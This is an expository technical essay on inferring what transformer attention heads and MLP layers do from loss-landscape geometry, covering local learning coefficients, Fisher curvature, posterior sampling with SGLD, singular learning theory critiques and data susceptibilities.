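# Identifying what neural network components do from loss-landscape geometry and posterior sampling

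## What it means to ask what a component does

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network does well on examples, but nobody assigns a job to any particular weight. Interpretability researchers try to work out which parts of the trained network do what. Most of them study activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes while it processes an input. A smaller group keeps the inputs fixed and shifts the weights slightly, on the theory that the way the network's errors grow carries information about what each part has learned. Researchers call the error, as a function of all the weights, the loss landscape. Its geometry is where it is flat, where it is steep, and in which directions.

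### The parts of a language model

Most of the experiments concern language models. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss on one prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Training lowers the average loss over a large body of text, and "the loss" on its own means that average.

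The models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back to them. The running total is called the residual stream, which Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, describe as the shared workspace through which the parts of the network communicate. Two kinds of part write to it. An attention head moves information between positions. At each token, it computes a weight for each earlier token and uses these weights to mix transformed information from those tokens. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately, passing its vector through a set of simple units called neurons. Pythia-1B, the openly released model that Ji and colleagues studied, has 16 layers, each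 with eight heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 parts.

*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a component as a chosen subset of the weights, usually the weights of one head or one MLP layer. This definition specifies a component's location but not its function. A head is a unit of the architecture, but whether it is also a unit of computation is an empirical question. One head may do several unrelated jobs, and one job may need several heads. When a job needs several heads, the set of components and connections that does it is called a circuit. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists locality, the idea that circuits sit in particular subsets of components, among the often unstated assumptions of interpretability research.

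### Kinds of attention head

Some heads do jobs that are easy to describe. Suppose an article mentions "Ottilie Krantz" near the top, and several paragraphs later the model reads "Ottilie" again. (Assume for simplicity that each name is a single token.) "Krantz" is a very good guess for the next token, even if the name never occurred in the training data. A small transformer can make this guess with two heads. A previous-token head attends from each position to the token just before it, so the position of "Krantz" now stores the information that "Ottilie" came before it. An induction head in a later layer uses this information to attend from the second "Ottilie" to "Krantz", and raises the probability of "Krantz" as the next token. Interpretability papers write the pattern as [A] [B] … [A] → [B]. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) credits Olsson and colleagues with discovering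 these heads and with giving six lines of evidence that they are a main mechanism by which models learn from the text in their context. When Baker and colleagues look for such patterns in data, they also require that the second token follow the first no more than 5% of the time in general, since otherwise memorizing common word pairs would explain the prediction just as well.

Multigram heads rely on this kind of memory. A multigram is a common sequence of tokens, possibly with gaps, such as "Chamber of Commerce" or "prevent … from". In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) classified all 16 heads of a two-layer transformer without MLP layers. They found two previous-token heads, two induction heads, one head that attends mostly to the current token, and 11 multigram heads. Three of the 11 tend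 to specialize in matching pairs, such as an opening and a closing bracket, or "neither" and "nor".

Several later experiments use these labels as ground truth, so it matters how the researchers assigned them. For each head, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with an average, took the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most, and checked them against pattern templates. They labeled a head by the pattern that explained more of these tokens than any other pattern did, so a head with 30% bracket patterns and 40% unexplained tokens could still count as a bracket head. They filled many of the gaps by manual inspection. "Multigram head" is partly a residual category, since it includes every head that fits none of the other descriptions. The labels describe heads at the end of training, and a head's role can change before then. One head that ended up supporting bracket matching had earlier completed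 words like "Fitzgerald".

In larger models, a behavioural test is more common. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ranks heads by how strongly they attend to the induction position in repeated blocks of random tokens, where memorised phrases don't help, and takes the top five in each model. The cut-off of five is a choice, and a model such as Pythia-2.8B, which has 1,024 heads, may have more induction heads than that.

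### Reading and altering activations

Activation-based methods are the standard way to find out what a component does. A probe is a simple model, often linear, trained to predict a quantity such as bracket-nesting depth from the activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. Ablation removes a component's output, for example by replacing it with zero or an average, and measures the change in the predictions. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that replaces each selected head's output with its mean activation on natural text and records the rise in loss at each token. Patching inserts an activation from one run of the network into another to test whether that activation accounts for the difference between them. Sparse autoencoders express a dense activation vector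 as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. These entries are candidate features, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that they still need causal validation.

Each method depends on assumptions. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, points out that patching assumes the chosen components account for all the causal pathways and that the patch does not activate a dormant parallel circuit. Sparse autoencoders assume that the dictionary matches the model's own features rather than an arbitrary rotation of them. Ablation has a well-known problem with backup components. If a second head takes over when the first is removed, the removal does little damage and the experimenter wrongly concludes that the first head did nothing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists backup behaviour among the things that automated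 circuit searches handle badly, and adds that testing components one at a time takes a lot of computation when there are many of them.

### Moving the weights instead

The alternative is to fix a set of inputs, change the weights of one component, and measure the loss. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) gives the simplest case, a neuron whose output is zero on every input. The weights that carry its output onwards multiply zero, so they can take any value without changing the model's predictions. A component built from such neurons therefore has weights that can change freely. In a model that reads a lot of repetitive text, the weights that determine where an induction head attends can change only a little before the head copies from the wrong place, which raises the loss at many repetitions.

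Most real components will lie somewhere in between, free to move in some directions but not in others. Ji and colleagues illustrate this with two weights whose displacements, $u$ and $v$, affect the predictions only through their sum, so that the extra loss is $(u+v)^2$. Raising one weight by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 leaves the loss unchanged, while raising both by 0.1 increases it by 0.04. Only one direction is constrained, but you would miss this if you moved the weights one at a time.

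A head in a real model has thousands of weights or more, so nobody can try every combination. The experimenter needs a rule for which moves to try, and the localized posterior is such a rule. It is a probability distribution over weight settings that favours low loss and stays near the trained weights $w^*$:

$$p(w) \propto \exp\left\{-n\beta\, L(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right\}$$

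Here $L(w)$ is the loss at the setting $w$. The inverse temperature $n\beta$ sets how strongly the rule penalises extra loss, and the localization strength $\gamma$ sets how strongly it holds the weights near their starting point. At $n\beta = 30$, a value that Wang and colleagues used, a setting with 0.01 extra loss is about 74% as likely as one with no extra loss at the same distance from the starting point, and a setting with 0.1 extra loss is about 5% as likely. The term "posterior" comes from Bayesian statistics, where it describes how plausible each setting is given the data.

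To study one component, the experimenter holds all the other weights fixed and draws many settings of that component's weights from the distribution, usually with SGLD, a sampler that takes noisy gradient steps. The weights of the dead neurons move as far as $\gamma$ allows, which doesn't raise the loss. The induction head's weights stay close to their trained values in the directions that affect the loss, and nearly every draw still raises the loss somewhat. Ji and colleagues compare the procedure to scattering marbles around a valley floor and noting the height at which each one settles.

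Ablation and posterior sampling are closely related. A change to a head's weights can affect the rest of the network only through the head's output, so, as Ji and colleagues observe, one could record the changed output, patch it into the original network, and get exactly the same predictions as with the changed weights. The two methods differ in the changes they make. Ablation makes one large change chosen by the experimenter, while posterior sampling makes many changes that depend partly on the loss, most of them smaller if $n\beta$ and $\gamma$ are set sensibly.

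### Importance, complexity and specialisation

"What does this head do?" can mean several things, and a method that answers one of them well may be silent on the others.

One may want to know how much the component matters, meaning how much worse the model would predict without it. Ablation tests this directly, though backups complicate the result. Different measurements can also rank components differently. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) reports on twelve heads in one block of a model that estimates properties of galaxies. One head came first on seven of eight probe targets but only seventh when the researchers ablated each head and measured the damage to the model's redshift estimates. These results are compatible because probes measure what information a head's output contains, while ablation measures how much one particular prediction depends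 on it.

A component with a simple job can matter more than one with a complicated job, so there is no reason to expect a ranking by complexity to match a ranking by importance. Copying whatever followed last time is a short rule, whereas a head that stores several hundred stock phrases should need more precisely specified weights. The local learning coefficient (LLC) is an attempt to measure this complexity. It describes how quickly the volume of nearby low-loss weight settings shrinks as the tolerated extra loss decreases. Wang and colleagues interpret it as the amount of information needed to specify the component's weights.

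Finally, one may ask which inputs a component matters for. The two induction heads in Wang and colleagues' small transformer follow the same rule, but ablating one of them does the most harm on repeated text full of punctuation and special characters, and the researchers call it a code head. The main measurement for this question is the susceptibility, which is the first-order change in a component's expected loss contribution when the data distribution shifts slightly. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) treats the susceptibilities of all components to a single token in its context as a response profile of the model.

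Ji and colleagues give a reason to expect some agreement between importance and geometry. If more of the output depends on a component's parameters, then removing its output should change the predictions more, and displacing its weights should raise the loss faster. The argument is plausible, but it concerns how steeply the loss rises, and the LLC omits much of that information. A claim that "geometry" tracks function therefore has to specify which geometric quantity and which sense of function. Even good answers about a component's importance, complexity and inputs would not describe its algorithm. Ji and colleagues state that these measurements cannot by themselves identify which computation a change in geometry reflects. Someone still has to examine the tokens and attention patterns to recognise induction.

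### Where the programme came from

Sumio Watanabe set out the underlying mathematics, singular learning theory, in a 2009 book. The theory covers statistical models in which many different parameter settings produce the same predictions. Classical results assume that this does not happen, but it is common in neural networks. In 2023, Lau, Wei and Murfet proposed a way to estimate the LLC of a trained network, and Hoogland and others proposed developmental interpretability, the idea that one can understand a network by following how its structure forms during training. According to Simon and colleagues, developmental interpretability grew out of the community that studies circuits and features, although its tools are quite different.

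Timaeus, a nonprofit research group, started in October 2023 with four people and $145,000 to pursue the idea, and worked closely with researchers at the University of Melbourne. It describes its successive tools as increasing in resolution, starting with the LLC of a whole model, then versions for single components and chosen datasets, and then susceptibilities. In 2026 its leaders joined researchers from the Alignment Team of the UK's AI Security Institute to form Resolution, a larger nonprofit that first launched as Sequent. Singular learning theory is now one of Resolution's several lines of work.

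Timaeus and its collaborators produced most of the experiments on components, and the studies have authors and methods in common. Baker and colleagues tested susceptibilities on the same two-layer transformer design that Wang and colleagues had used, and counted recovering the induction circuit described in that earlier work as a success. This is a reasonable first test of a new method, but agreement between these papers is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be, because the same mistake in the sampler or the head labels could affect all of them.

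In 2026, Ji, Wang and Sun, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, who were not part of the group, published a study of a bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B. They identified the circuit by interventions alone, then compared it with the local geometry of all 144 components at 154 points in training. They also argue that earlier estimates in models of this size could not be checked against an independently established mechanism, and that there was no standard for how far a sampler may move the weights before the estimate describes a different model.

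## What theory says about the loss around a component

The LLC is the exponent that describes how fast the region of nearby weight settings with extra loss of at most $\varepsilon$ shrinks as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. The size of this region depends on the units of the weights and on how far out one looks, but the exponent depends on neither.

### The volume law

Let $K(u)$ be the extra loss from displacing the weights by $u$. For a single weight with $K = u^2$, the extra loss stays within the allowance $\varepsilon$ when $u$ is between $-\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. This interval has length $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so the exponent is 1/2. If $K = u^4$ instead, the interval has length $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$ and the exponent is 1/4. At $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the interval is 0.02 long for the first weight and 0.2 for the second. A weight that the network does not use can move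 anywhere at every $\varepsilon$, so its exponent is 0.

When weights affect the loss separately, their exponents add. For $u^2 + v^2$, the permitted region is a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, so the exponent is 1. If the loss is a sum of separate parabolas in $d$ weights, the exponent is $d/2$, which is the largest possible value and the one classical statistics assumes. The two weights in $(u+v)^2$ have a combined exponent of only 1/2, because the permitted region is a diagonal strip whose width shrinks like $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ while its length stays the same.

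The loss $u^2v^2$ behaves differently again. It is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the best settings form a cross. If both weights range from −1 to 1, the region with $u^2v^2 < \varepsilon$ has area $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,(2 + \log(1/\varepsilon))$. The exponent is still 1/2, but the logarithm makes the area shrink a little more slowly than $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the general law for losses that, like these, have a convergent power series around every point:

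$$V(\varepsilon) \sim c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,\bigl(\log(1/\varepsilon)\bigr)^{m-1} \qquad (\varepsilon \to 0)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient and the whole number $m$ is its multiplicity, which is 2 for $u^2v^2$ and 1 in the other examples with a positive exponent. The coefficient is "local" when one computes the volume in a small neighbourhood of a particular solution. Mathematicians can work out $\lambda$ by hand for small models using resolution of singularities, a technique from algebraic geometry, but nobody can do this for a language model.

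Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the volume by about $2^{-\lambda}$. Picking out a setting that is twice as good therefore takes about $\lambda$ more bits, which is why the coefficient can be read as an amount of information. The coefficient does not depend on the constant $c$, so it is the same for the losses $u^2$ and $1{,}000{,}000\,u^2$.

### One component, one kind of data

To apply the law to a component, Wang and colleagues split the trained weights into the component's own, $v^*$, and all the others, $u^*$, which they hold fixed. They also choose a data distribution $q'$ on which to compute the loss. If $\mathrm{vol}(t)$ is the volume of settings $v$ near $v^*$ with extra loss below $t$ on that data, the refined coefficient is

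$$\lambda(w^*; V, q') = -\lim_{t \to 0^+} \log_2 \frac{\mathrm{vol}(t/2)}{\mathrm{vol}(t)}$$

When $q'$ is the training distribution, this is the weight-refined LLC of the component. When all the weights can vary and only the data changes, it is the data-refined LLC of the whole model. One can also refine the weights and the data together, for instance to measure the LLC of one head's weights on computer code.

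The definition requires $v^*$ to be a local minimum of the chosen loss. A network trained on mixed text has no particular reason to sit at a minimum of its loss on code, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot confirm a minimum even for the training loss. Ji and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the loss. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and compare the altered model's predictions with those of the trained model:

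$$K(u) = \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{w^*}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{w^*+u}(\cdot \mid x)\bigr)$$

$K$ is zero at the trained weights and never negative, so every checkpoint is an exact minimum. However, $K$ measures only how much the predictions change, not whether they get worse.

Ji and colleagues also derive a consequence of this loss for data refinement. Suppose two datasets contain the same inputs in different proportions, and no input is more than $B$ times as common in one as in the other. Then at every weight setting, the extra loss on one dataset is at most $B$ times the extra loss on the other. A constant factor does not change an exponent, so both datasets give the same $\lambda$. Doubling the share of code in a corpus would therefore not change any component's exact coefficient. By the same reasoning, discarding everything except the code could not raise the coefficient, but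 could lower it because some constraints might disappear.

Wang and colleagues predicted that induction heads would have a higher coefficient on code than on the training text, and their estimates agreed. There is no strict contradiction, since they used the ordinary loss and a separate code dataset. Still, the more natural explanation is that code has many repeated patterns, so its loss rises more steeply when an induction head's weights move, and this steepness affects the estimates but not the exact coefficient.

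### From a volume to an average

Nobody can measure a volume in thousands of dimensions directly. The estimator uses an average over draws from the localized posterior instead:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[L(w)] - L(w^*)\bigr)$$

In words, it is the average loss of the draws minus the loss at the trained weights, multiplied by the inverse temperature. To see why this gives an exponent, write $\tau$ for $n\beta$. If the volume with extra loss below $\varepsilon$ grows like $\varepsilon^\lambda$, then the volume with extra loss close to $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^{\lambda-1}$. The posterior multiplies this by $e^{-\tau\varepsilon}$, and the average extra loss is

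$$\frac{\int_0^\infty \varepsilon \cdot \varepsilon^{\lambda-1} e^{-\tau\varepsilon}\,d\varepsilon}{\int_0^\infty \varepsilon^{\lambda-1} e^{-\tau\varepsilon}\,d\varepsilon} = \frac{\lambda}{\tau}$$

The draws reach losses of around $\lambda/\tau$, and multiplying by $\tau$ gives $\lambda$. This calculation assumes that the volume law already holds at those losses and that the localization term is too weak to matter there. Both assumptions become more reasonable as $\tau$ grows.

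The estimate can converge slowly as $\tau$ grows. According to Ji and colleagues, a multiplicity $m$ above 1 lowers it by roughly $(m-1)/\log\tau$. For $u^2v^2$ on the square, localized only by the square's edges, the true value is 0.5, but an exact calculation gives about 0.31 at $\tau = 30$ and 0.44 at $\tau = 1{,}000{,}000$. Sampling introduces further error.

The estimate can also be negative, even though the exact coefficient cannot. Suppose the loss is $\frac12(u-b)^2$ and the experimenter centres the posterior at $u = 0$, a distance $b$ from the minimum. Many draws then land closer to the minimum than the centre is. With $b = 0.1$ and both $\tau$ and the localization strength $\gamma$ equal to 100, the formula in Ji and colleagues' appendix gives −0.125. A negative estimate therefore suggests that the network had not finished minimising that loss.

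### Curvature and the count of constrained directions

For small displacements $u$, a smooth loss is usually approximately quadratic. With the KL loss above, the Fisher information matrix $F$ is the matrix of second derivatives at the trained weights, so $K(u) \approx \frac12 u^\top F u$. Rotating the coordinates can always split this quadratic into one term per direction, each with its own curvature $\mu_i$, an eigenvalue of $F$. The trace of $F$ is the sum of these curvatures.

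In this case the estimate has an exact formula. The localization term acts as a Gaussian prior of width $r$, with $\gamma = 1/r^2$. In a direction with curvature $\mu$, the prior and the loss together give a Gaussian posterior whose variance is $r^2/(1+\tau r^2\mu)$. The average extra loss in that direction is $\mu/2$ times the variance. Multiplying by $\tau$ and adding up the directions gives

$$q(\tau, r) = \frac12 \sum_i \frac{\tau r^2 \mu_i}{1 + \tau r^2 \mu_i}$$

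Take a component with just three directions, in which $\tau r^2\mu$ is 100, 1 and 0.01. The steep direction contributes 0.495, the middle one 0.25 and the shallow one 0.005, which makes 0.75. The exact coefficient is 1.5, because all three directions are curved and each counts for one half in the limit. The estimate approaches 1.5 only as $\tau$ rises:

| $\tau$ multiplied by | Steep direction | Middle direction | Shallow direction | Estimate |
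|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.495 | 0.250 | 0.005 | 0.750 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.495 | 0.250 | 1.245 |
| 10,000 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.495 | 1.495 |

A direction counts as constrained once its curvature is well above $1/(\tau r^2)$. If a component had some steep directions, some flat ones and nothing in between, the number of constrained directions would stay steady over a wide range of $\tau$. Ji and colleagues found no such gap in Pythia-1B, where the number keeps growing as $\tau$ rises and so depends on the threshold chosen.

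At the other extreme, when $\tau r^2\mu$ is small in every direction, the denominators are all close to 1 and the estimate is approximately $\frac12\tau r^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,F$. This is proportional to the sum of the steepness in each direction, so a direction twice as steep contributes twice as much. The estimator therefore returns roughly a count or a sum, depending on its settings.

Both also depend on how the weights are scaled. Doubling one matrix inside a head and halving the next can leave the head's function unchanged but still change the trace, because the prior now allows a different displacement relative to the size of each matrix's weights. The exact coefficient is unaffected. Ji and colleagues measure each displacement relative to the typical size of the weights in its matrix, which is a sensible choice but not the only one.

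### Beyond the parabola

When the draws move further out, the loss departs from its parabola. For a displacement $rz$, where $z$ is a random Gaussian direction, Ji and colleagues expand the average extra loss as

$$\mathbb{E}_z K(rz) = r^2 A + r^4 B + O(r^6), \qquad A = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}\,F$$

The cubic term vanishes because $z$ and $-z$ are equally likely, so the first correction is quartic. For small $r$, it adds $\tau r^4 B$ to the curvature-only estimate. $B$ is positive if the loss, averaged over directions, rises faster than the parabola, and negative if it rises more slowly.

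For the loss $u^2/2 + cu^4$, the correction is $3c\tau r^4$. Doubling $r$ while $\tau r^2$ is still small multiplies the curvature part by about 4 and the correction by 16, so if the sampler's draws are too far from the minimum, the estimate can be mostly correction. The true coefficient is 1/2 for any $c$. The correction describes the loss at the distance of the draws and does not affect the limit. A purely quartic direction, $K = u^4$, has no curvature at the minimum, so the curvature formula gives 0 at every temperature, but the true coefficient is 1/4.

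As a check, one can compute the LLC estimate twice on the same draws, once with the real loss and once with the parabola. If the two results agree, the estimate provides no information beyond the Fisher information.

### When the coefficient is half a rank

Ji and colleagues also prove a connection between the exact coefficient and the network's predictions. They define the response map, a function that takes the component's weights and returns a vector of the changes in the log-odds of every possible output on every input. Close to the trained weights, the loss lies between two constant multiples of this vector's squared length, so the loss and the squared length have the same exponent.

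The rank of the response map is the number of independent ways small weight changes can alter the predictions. If the rank is a constant $\varrho$ near the trained weights, there are coordinates in which the loss behaves like $s_1^2 + \dots + s_\varrho^2$, so $\lambda = \varrho/2$. For $(u+v)^2$, the rank is 1 and the coefficient is 1/2, as before.

Freezing weights can easily violate the constant-rank condition. Let the response be $y + x^2$ and the loss its square. With both weights free, the rank is 1 everywhere near the origin and the coefficient is 1/2. Now fix $y$ at zero, as the weight-refined LLC fixes every weight outside the component. The response becomes $x^2$, whose slope is zero at the origin and nonzero on either side, so the rank is not constant. Using the rank at the origin would give a coefficient of 0, but the loss is $x^4$ and the coefficient is 1/4.

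It is unclear how often trained networks get into this position, but there is reason to think it is rare. In a model built from smooth operations, the rank falls below its maximum only on thin sets of weight settings. Dmitry Vaintrob similarly argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that a small mismatch between an idealised singular loss and the real one generally destroys the singularity, leaving only the exact symmetries of the architecture.

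If that is right, the exact weight-refined LLCs of two heads with the same shape in the same layer would almost always be equal under Ji and colleagues' version of the loss, even if one head completed brackets and the other stored stock phrases. The differences experimenters find between heads would come entirely from finite temperature, where thousands of slightly curved directions count as partly constrained or as free.

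Vaintrob's example is a weight matrix approximated by a product of two smaller ones. In real networks, most of the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts in each direction, fall off gradually, roughly as $i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.5. At $\alpha = 0.4$, the hundredth value is still 16% of the first and the thousandth is 6%, so there is no clear point past which the values can be treated as zero. The singular limit would be a good guide if many of the values were zero and the rest were clearly larger. Vaintrob says the asymptotic prediction fails even to first order when the values fall off gradually, though he skips over much of the mathematics and promises a fuller account.

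### Where geometry and function come apart

Ji and colleagues work out in full models with one or two weights, which are some of the clearest examples of why it is risky to infer a component's job from its coefficient. In the simplest, a weight $\theta$ has the trained value 1 and the loss is $\frac12 s^2(\theta-1)^2$. The coefficient is 1/2 for every positive $s$. Setting the weight to zero raises the loss by $s^2/2$, which is 50 for $s = 10$ and 0.00005 for $s = 0.01$. The coefficient reflects that the data constrain the weight, but not how much the loss depends on it. The Fisher information is $s^2$, so curvature would rank the two cases correctly.

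Redundancy causes a different failure. Let the output be $a + b - ab$, with both parts trained to 1. Setting either part to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero makes it 0, so each part is a backup for the other. In terms of the displacements $u = a - 1$ and $v = b - 1$, the output changes by $-uv$ and the squared error is $u^2v^2$. If one part stays at its trained value, the other can change without affecting the error. Each part therefore has a coefficient of 0 on its own, although the two together have a coefficient of 1/2. Examining the parts one at a time misses their joint contribution, whether the method is ablation or loss geometry.

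With $(u+v)^2$, adding up the individual coefficients instead gives too large a value for the pair. Each weight has a coefficient of 1/2 on its own and the pair also has 1/2, so the sum counts one constraint twice. Ji and colleagues prove that for parabolic losses the estimate for a group never exceeds the sum of its members' estimates. This result does not apply to the backup example because its loss has no parabolic part.

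Ablation can miss effects that loss-landscape geometry detects. Suppose a component writes the sum of two signals, one that depends only on position and one that depends on context, and the second is always zero on some synthetic test text. Replacing the component's output with its average at each position changes nothing on that text, because the output already equals that average. But the strength of the first signal still affects the predictions, so the component has a coefficient of 1/2. On natural text, where the second signal varies, the same replacement makes the predictions worse. If a component has a positive coefficient but ablating it has no effect, that could therefore be a reason to try richer inputs.

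Even the full Fisher matrix and the coefficient together can miss a computation. Another of Ji and colleagues' models has two components with strengths $a$ and $b$, and a loss of

$$K(a,b) = \log\cosh a + \log\cosh b + \log\cosh(\kappa ab)$$

The last term comes from a part of the output that depends on the product of the two strengths. Near zero it is proportional to $a^2b^2$, which is too small to affect the curvature, so the Fisher matrix is the same for every $\kappa$ and the coefficient is always 1. But when both strengths are 1, the last term adds nothing if $\kappa = 0$ and 2.3 if $\kappa = 3$. The mixed quartic terms can therefore distinguish the network that multiplies its two signals together ($\kappa = 3$) from the one that doesn't ($\kappa = 0$), while the Fisher matrix and the coefficient at the trained point cannot.

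There is also a simple argument that no volume, curvature or coefficient computed from the loss could identify a component's function. Swapping two tokens, say the closing bracket and the word "Tuesday", throughout a language model's training text and in its input and output tables leaves the loss at every weight setting unchanged, so all of these quantities stay the same too. But a head that used to close brackets now predicts "Tuesday". Measurements on chosen data do take token identity into account, but whatever they show about function depends on the experimenter's choice of text.

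### Does the geometry describe what gradient descent finds?

Watanabe's theorems concern Bayesian prediction, which averages over all weight settings and gives more influence to those that fit the data better. Levine explains that, under Watanabe's conditions, the expected error on new data is about $\lambda/n$ after $n$ examples, and the posterior increasingly favours solutions with a small $\lambda$ as $n$ grows. For example, if two regions fit equally well and have $\lambda$ values of 10 and 12, with no logarithmic factors, the odds shift towards the first by a factor of about $n^2$, ignoring constant factors. After 10,000 examples, that factor is 100 million.

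Gradient descent, by contrast, moves one weight setting downhill until training stops, and the theorems do not show that it ends up where the posterior is concentrated. Levine lists connecting gradient descent to the posterior as an open problem. One difficulty is that training often pauses near saddle points, where some directions lead further down. At a saddle, the volume of settings with loss no higher than the current one does not shrink to zero, so the usual definition of the local coefficient does not apply, which is a problem for anyone who wants to follow a component through training.

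In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Joar Skalse argues that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalise from limited data. In his view, the explanation depends on which functions a network's weights encode most readily, which the theory barely addresses. As a counterexample, he constructs a Bayesian learner with 15 parameters that fits polynomials of degree four. It satisfies the theory's assumptions, but its parameters are set up so that it favours an intuitively implausible polynomial over a plausible one.

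Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, replied that the coefficient is computed from the map between parameters and predictions, so the theory does take that map into account. He is right, but Skalse's example still shows that a low coefficient means a function is easy to specify in this particular parametrisation, which need not be what a person would call simple. In the discussion under the post, Daniel Murfet largely accepted the point about generalisation and said he valued the theory for understanding phase transitions and emergent structure. Calling the LLC a measure of a component's complexity therefore requires separate evidence that complexity in the network's parametrisation matches complexity as people judge it.

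Skalse was less worried than Murfet about the gap between gradient descent and Bayesian learning. He had co-written *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2021), which estimated how often gradient descent arrives at a given function and found that this correlated strongly with the function's Bayesian probability across a range of architectures and datasets. But many different weight settings can produce the same function, so the result does not show that training finds the regions of weight space that the posterior favours.

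In a more recent result about the weights themselves, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (*Almost Bayesian*, 2026) model late-stage gradient descent as diffusion through a porous material. They conclude that, under reasonable settings, its local steady state is effectively a tempered posterior, adjusted for which regions the process can reach. This applies to plain stochastic gradient descent, and only if a steady state exists. Most language models are trained with other optimisers. Jesse Hoogland, a founder of Timaeus, treats whether the Bayesian predictions carry over as an empirical question, and describes much of the work as testing it (AXRP podcast interview, *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, 2024).

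Many measurements on components do not depend on whether gradient descent resembles sampling from a posterior. For example, the average effect on the loss of small changes to one head's weights is a fact about that head, however the network was trained. Vaintrob makes a similar point about the field's experiments, including those on attention heads. He considers them good work and thinks they measure what a physicist would call thermodynamic quantities, which do not require a singularity or an infinite-data limit.

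This defence does without the limit, so no theorem links a head's estimate to how well the network generalises, and nothing guarantees that the estimate approximates an exponent. The definition of the measured quantity then includes the temperature, the localization strength and the units of the weights. Estimates at $\tau = 30$ and $\tau = 3{,}000$ therefore measure different properties of a head, and they can rank two heads differently by complexity without either being wrong.

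## What theory says about a component's response to a change in the data

An LLC estimate is one number per head, and it does not show which kinds of text the head matters for. Repeating the estimate on other data, as Wang and colleagues did with code, requires new sampling for each dataset. A susceptibility measures a component's response to a small shift in the data, and it can be estimated using only samples from the original posterior. The name comes from physics, where magnetic susceptibility measures how a material's magnetisation changes in a weak external field.

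### From a derivative to a covariance

Let $q$ be the training distribution and $q'$ a second distribution, say computer code. The mixture $q_h = (1-h)\,q + h\,q'$ replaces a share $h$ of the training text with code. Its average loss is $L + h\,\Delta L$, where $\Delta L$ is the loss on code minus the loss on the training text. Each $h$ therefore has its own localized posterior. Write $\phi_C(w) = L(w) - L(w^*)$ for the excess loss when only the weights of component $C$ move. Baker and colleagues define the susceptibility as

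$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{d}{dh}\,\mathbb{E}_h[\phi_C]\,\Big|_{h=0}$$

The excess loss is always the one on the original training text. Only the distribution of the weights changes with $h$.

To estimate this derivative, one would seem to need draws from at least two posteriors. But the shift just multiplies the probability of each weight setting by $e^{-n\beta h\,\Delta L(w)}$, which for small $h$ is about $1 - n\beta h\,\Delta L(w)$. Because probabilities must still add up to one, the relative change for a setting $w$ is $-n\beta h\,(\Delta L(w) - \mathbb{E}[\Delta L])$. Settings that do worse than average on code, compared with the training text, become less likely. The expected excess loss then changes by

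$$\mathbb{E}_h[\phi_C] - \mathbb{E}[\phi_C] \approx -n\beta h\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\phi_C\,(\Delta L - \mathbb{E}[\Delta L])\bigr] = -n\beta h\,\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_C, \Delta L)$$

and dividing by $n\beta h$ gives

$$\chi = -\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_C, \Delta L)$$

The covariance is taken under the unshifted posterior, so it can be estimated for each dataset without retraining the network or sampling again. Each component still requires its own draws, and each draw takes about as much compute as a training step plus one evaluation per dataset. Baker and colleagues estimate the cost for all the attention heads of Pythia-1.4B at about $5,000 per checkpoint.

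The derivative describes the localized posterior, which stays around the same trained weights however the data change, but a network trained on the mixture could reach different weights.

Baker and colleagues also describe the susceptibility as a kind of rate of change of the LLC, which is only loosely right. Shifting the data changes an LLC estimate both by moving the draws and by changing the loss being averaged, and the susceptibility includes only the first effect. For a single parabola without localization, the two effects cancel in the LLC estimate, but the susceptibility is negative if the new data make the parabola steeper. Susceptibilities therefore respond to steepness, which does not affect the exact LLC.

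### One token at a time

The second dataset can be as small as one token $y$ in one context $x$. With $\ell_{xy}(w) = -\log p(y \mid x, w)$ for the loss on that token, the per-token susceptibility is

$$\chi_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_C,\ \ell_{xy} - L)$$

Covariance is linear, and the average of $\ell_{xy}$ over a dataset is the loss on that dataset. Averaging $\chi_{xy}$ over all the tokens in a code corpus therefore gives the susceptibility to code. The average over the training distribution is zero.

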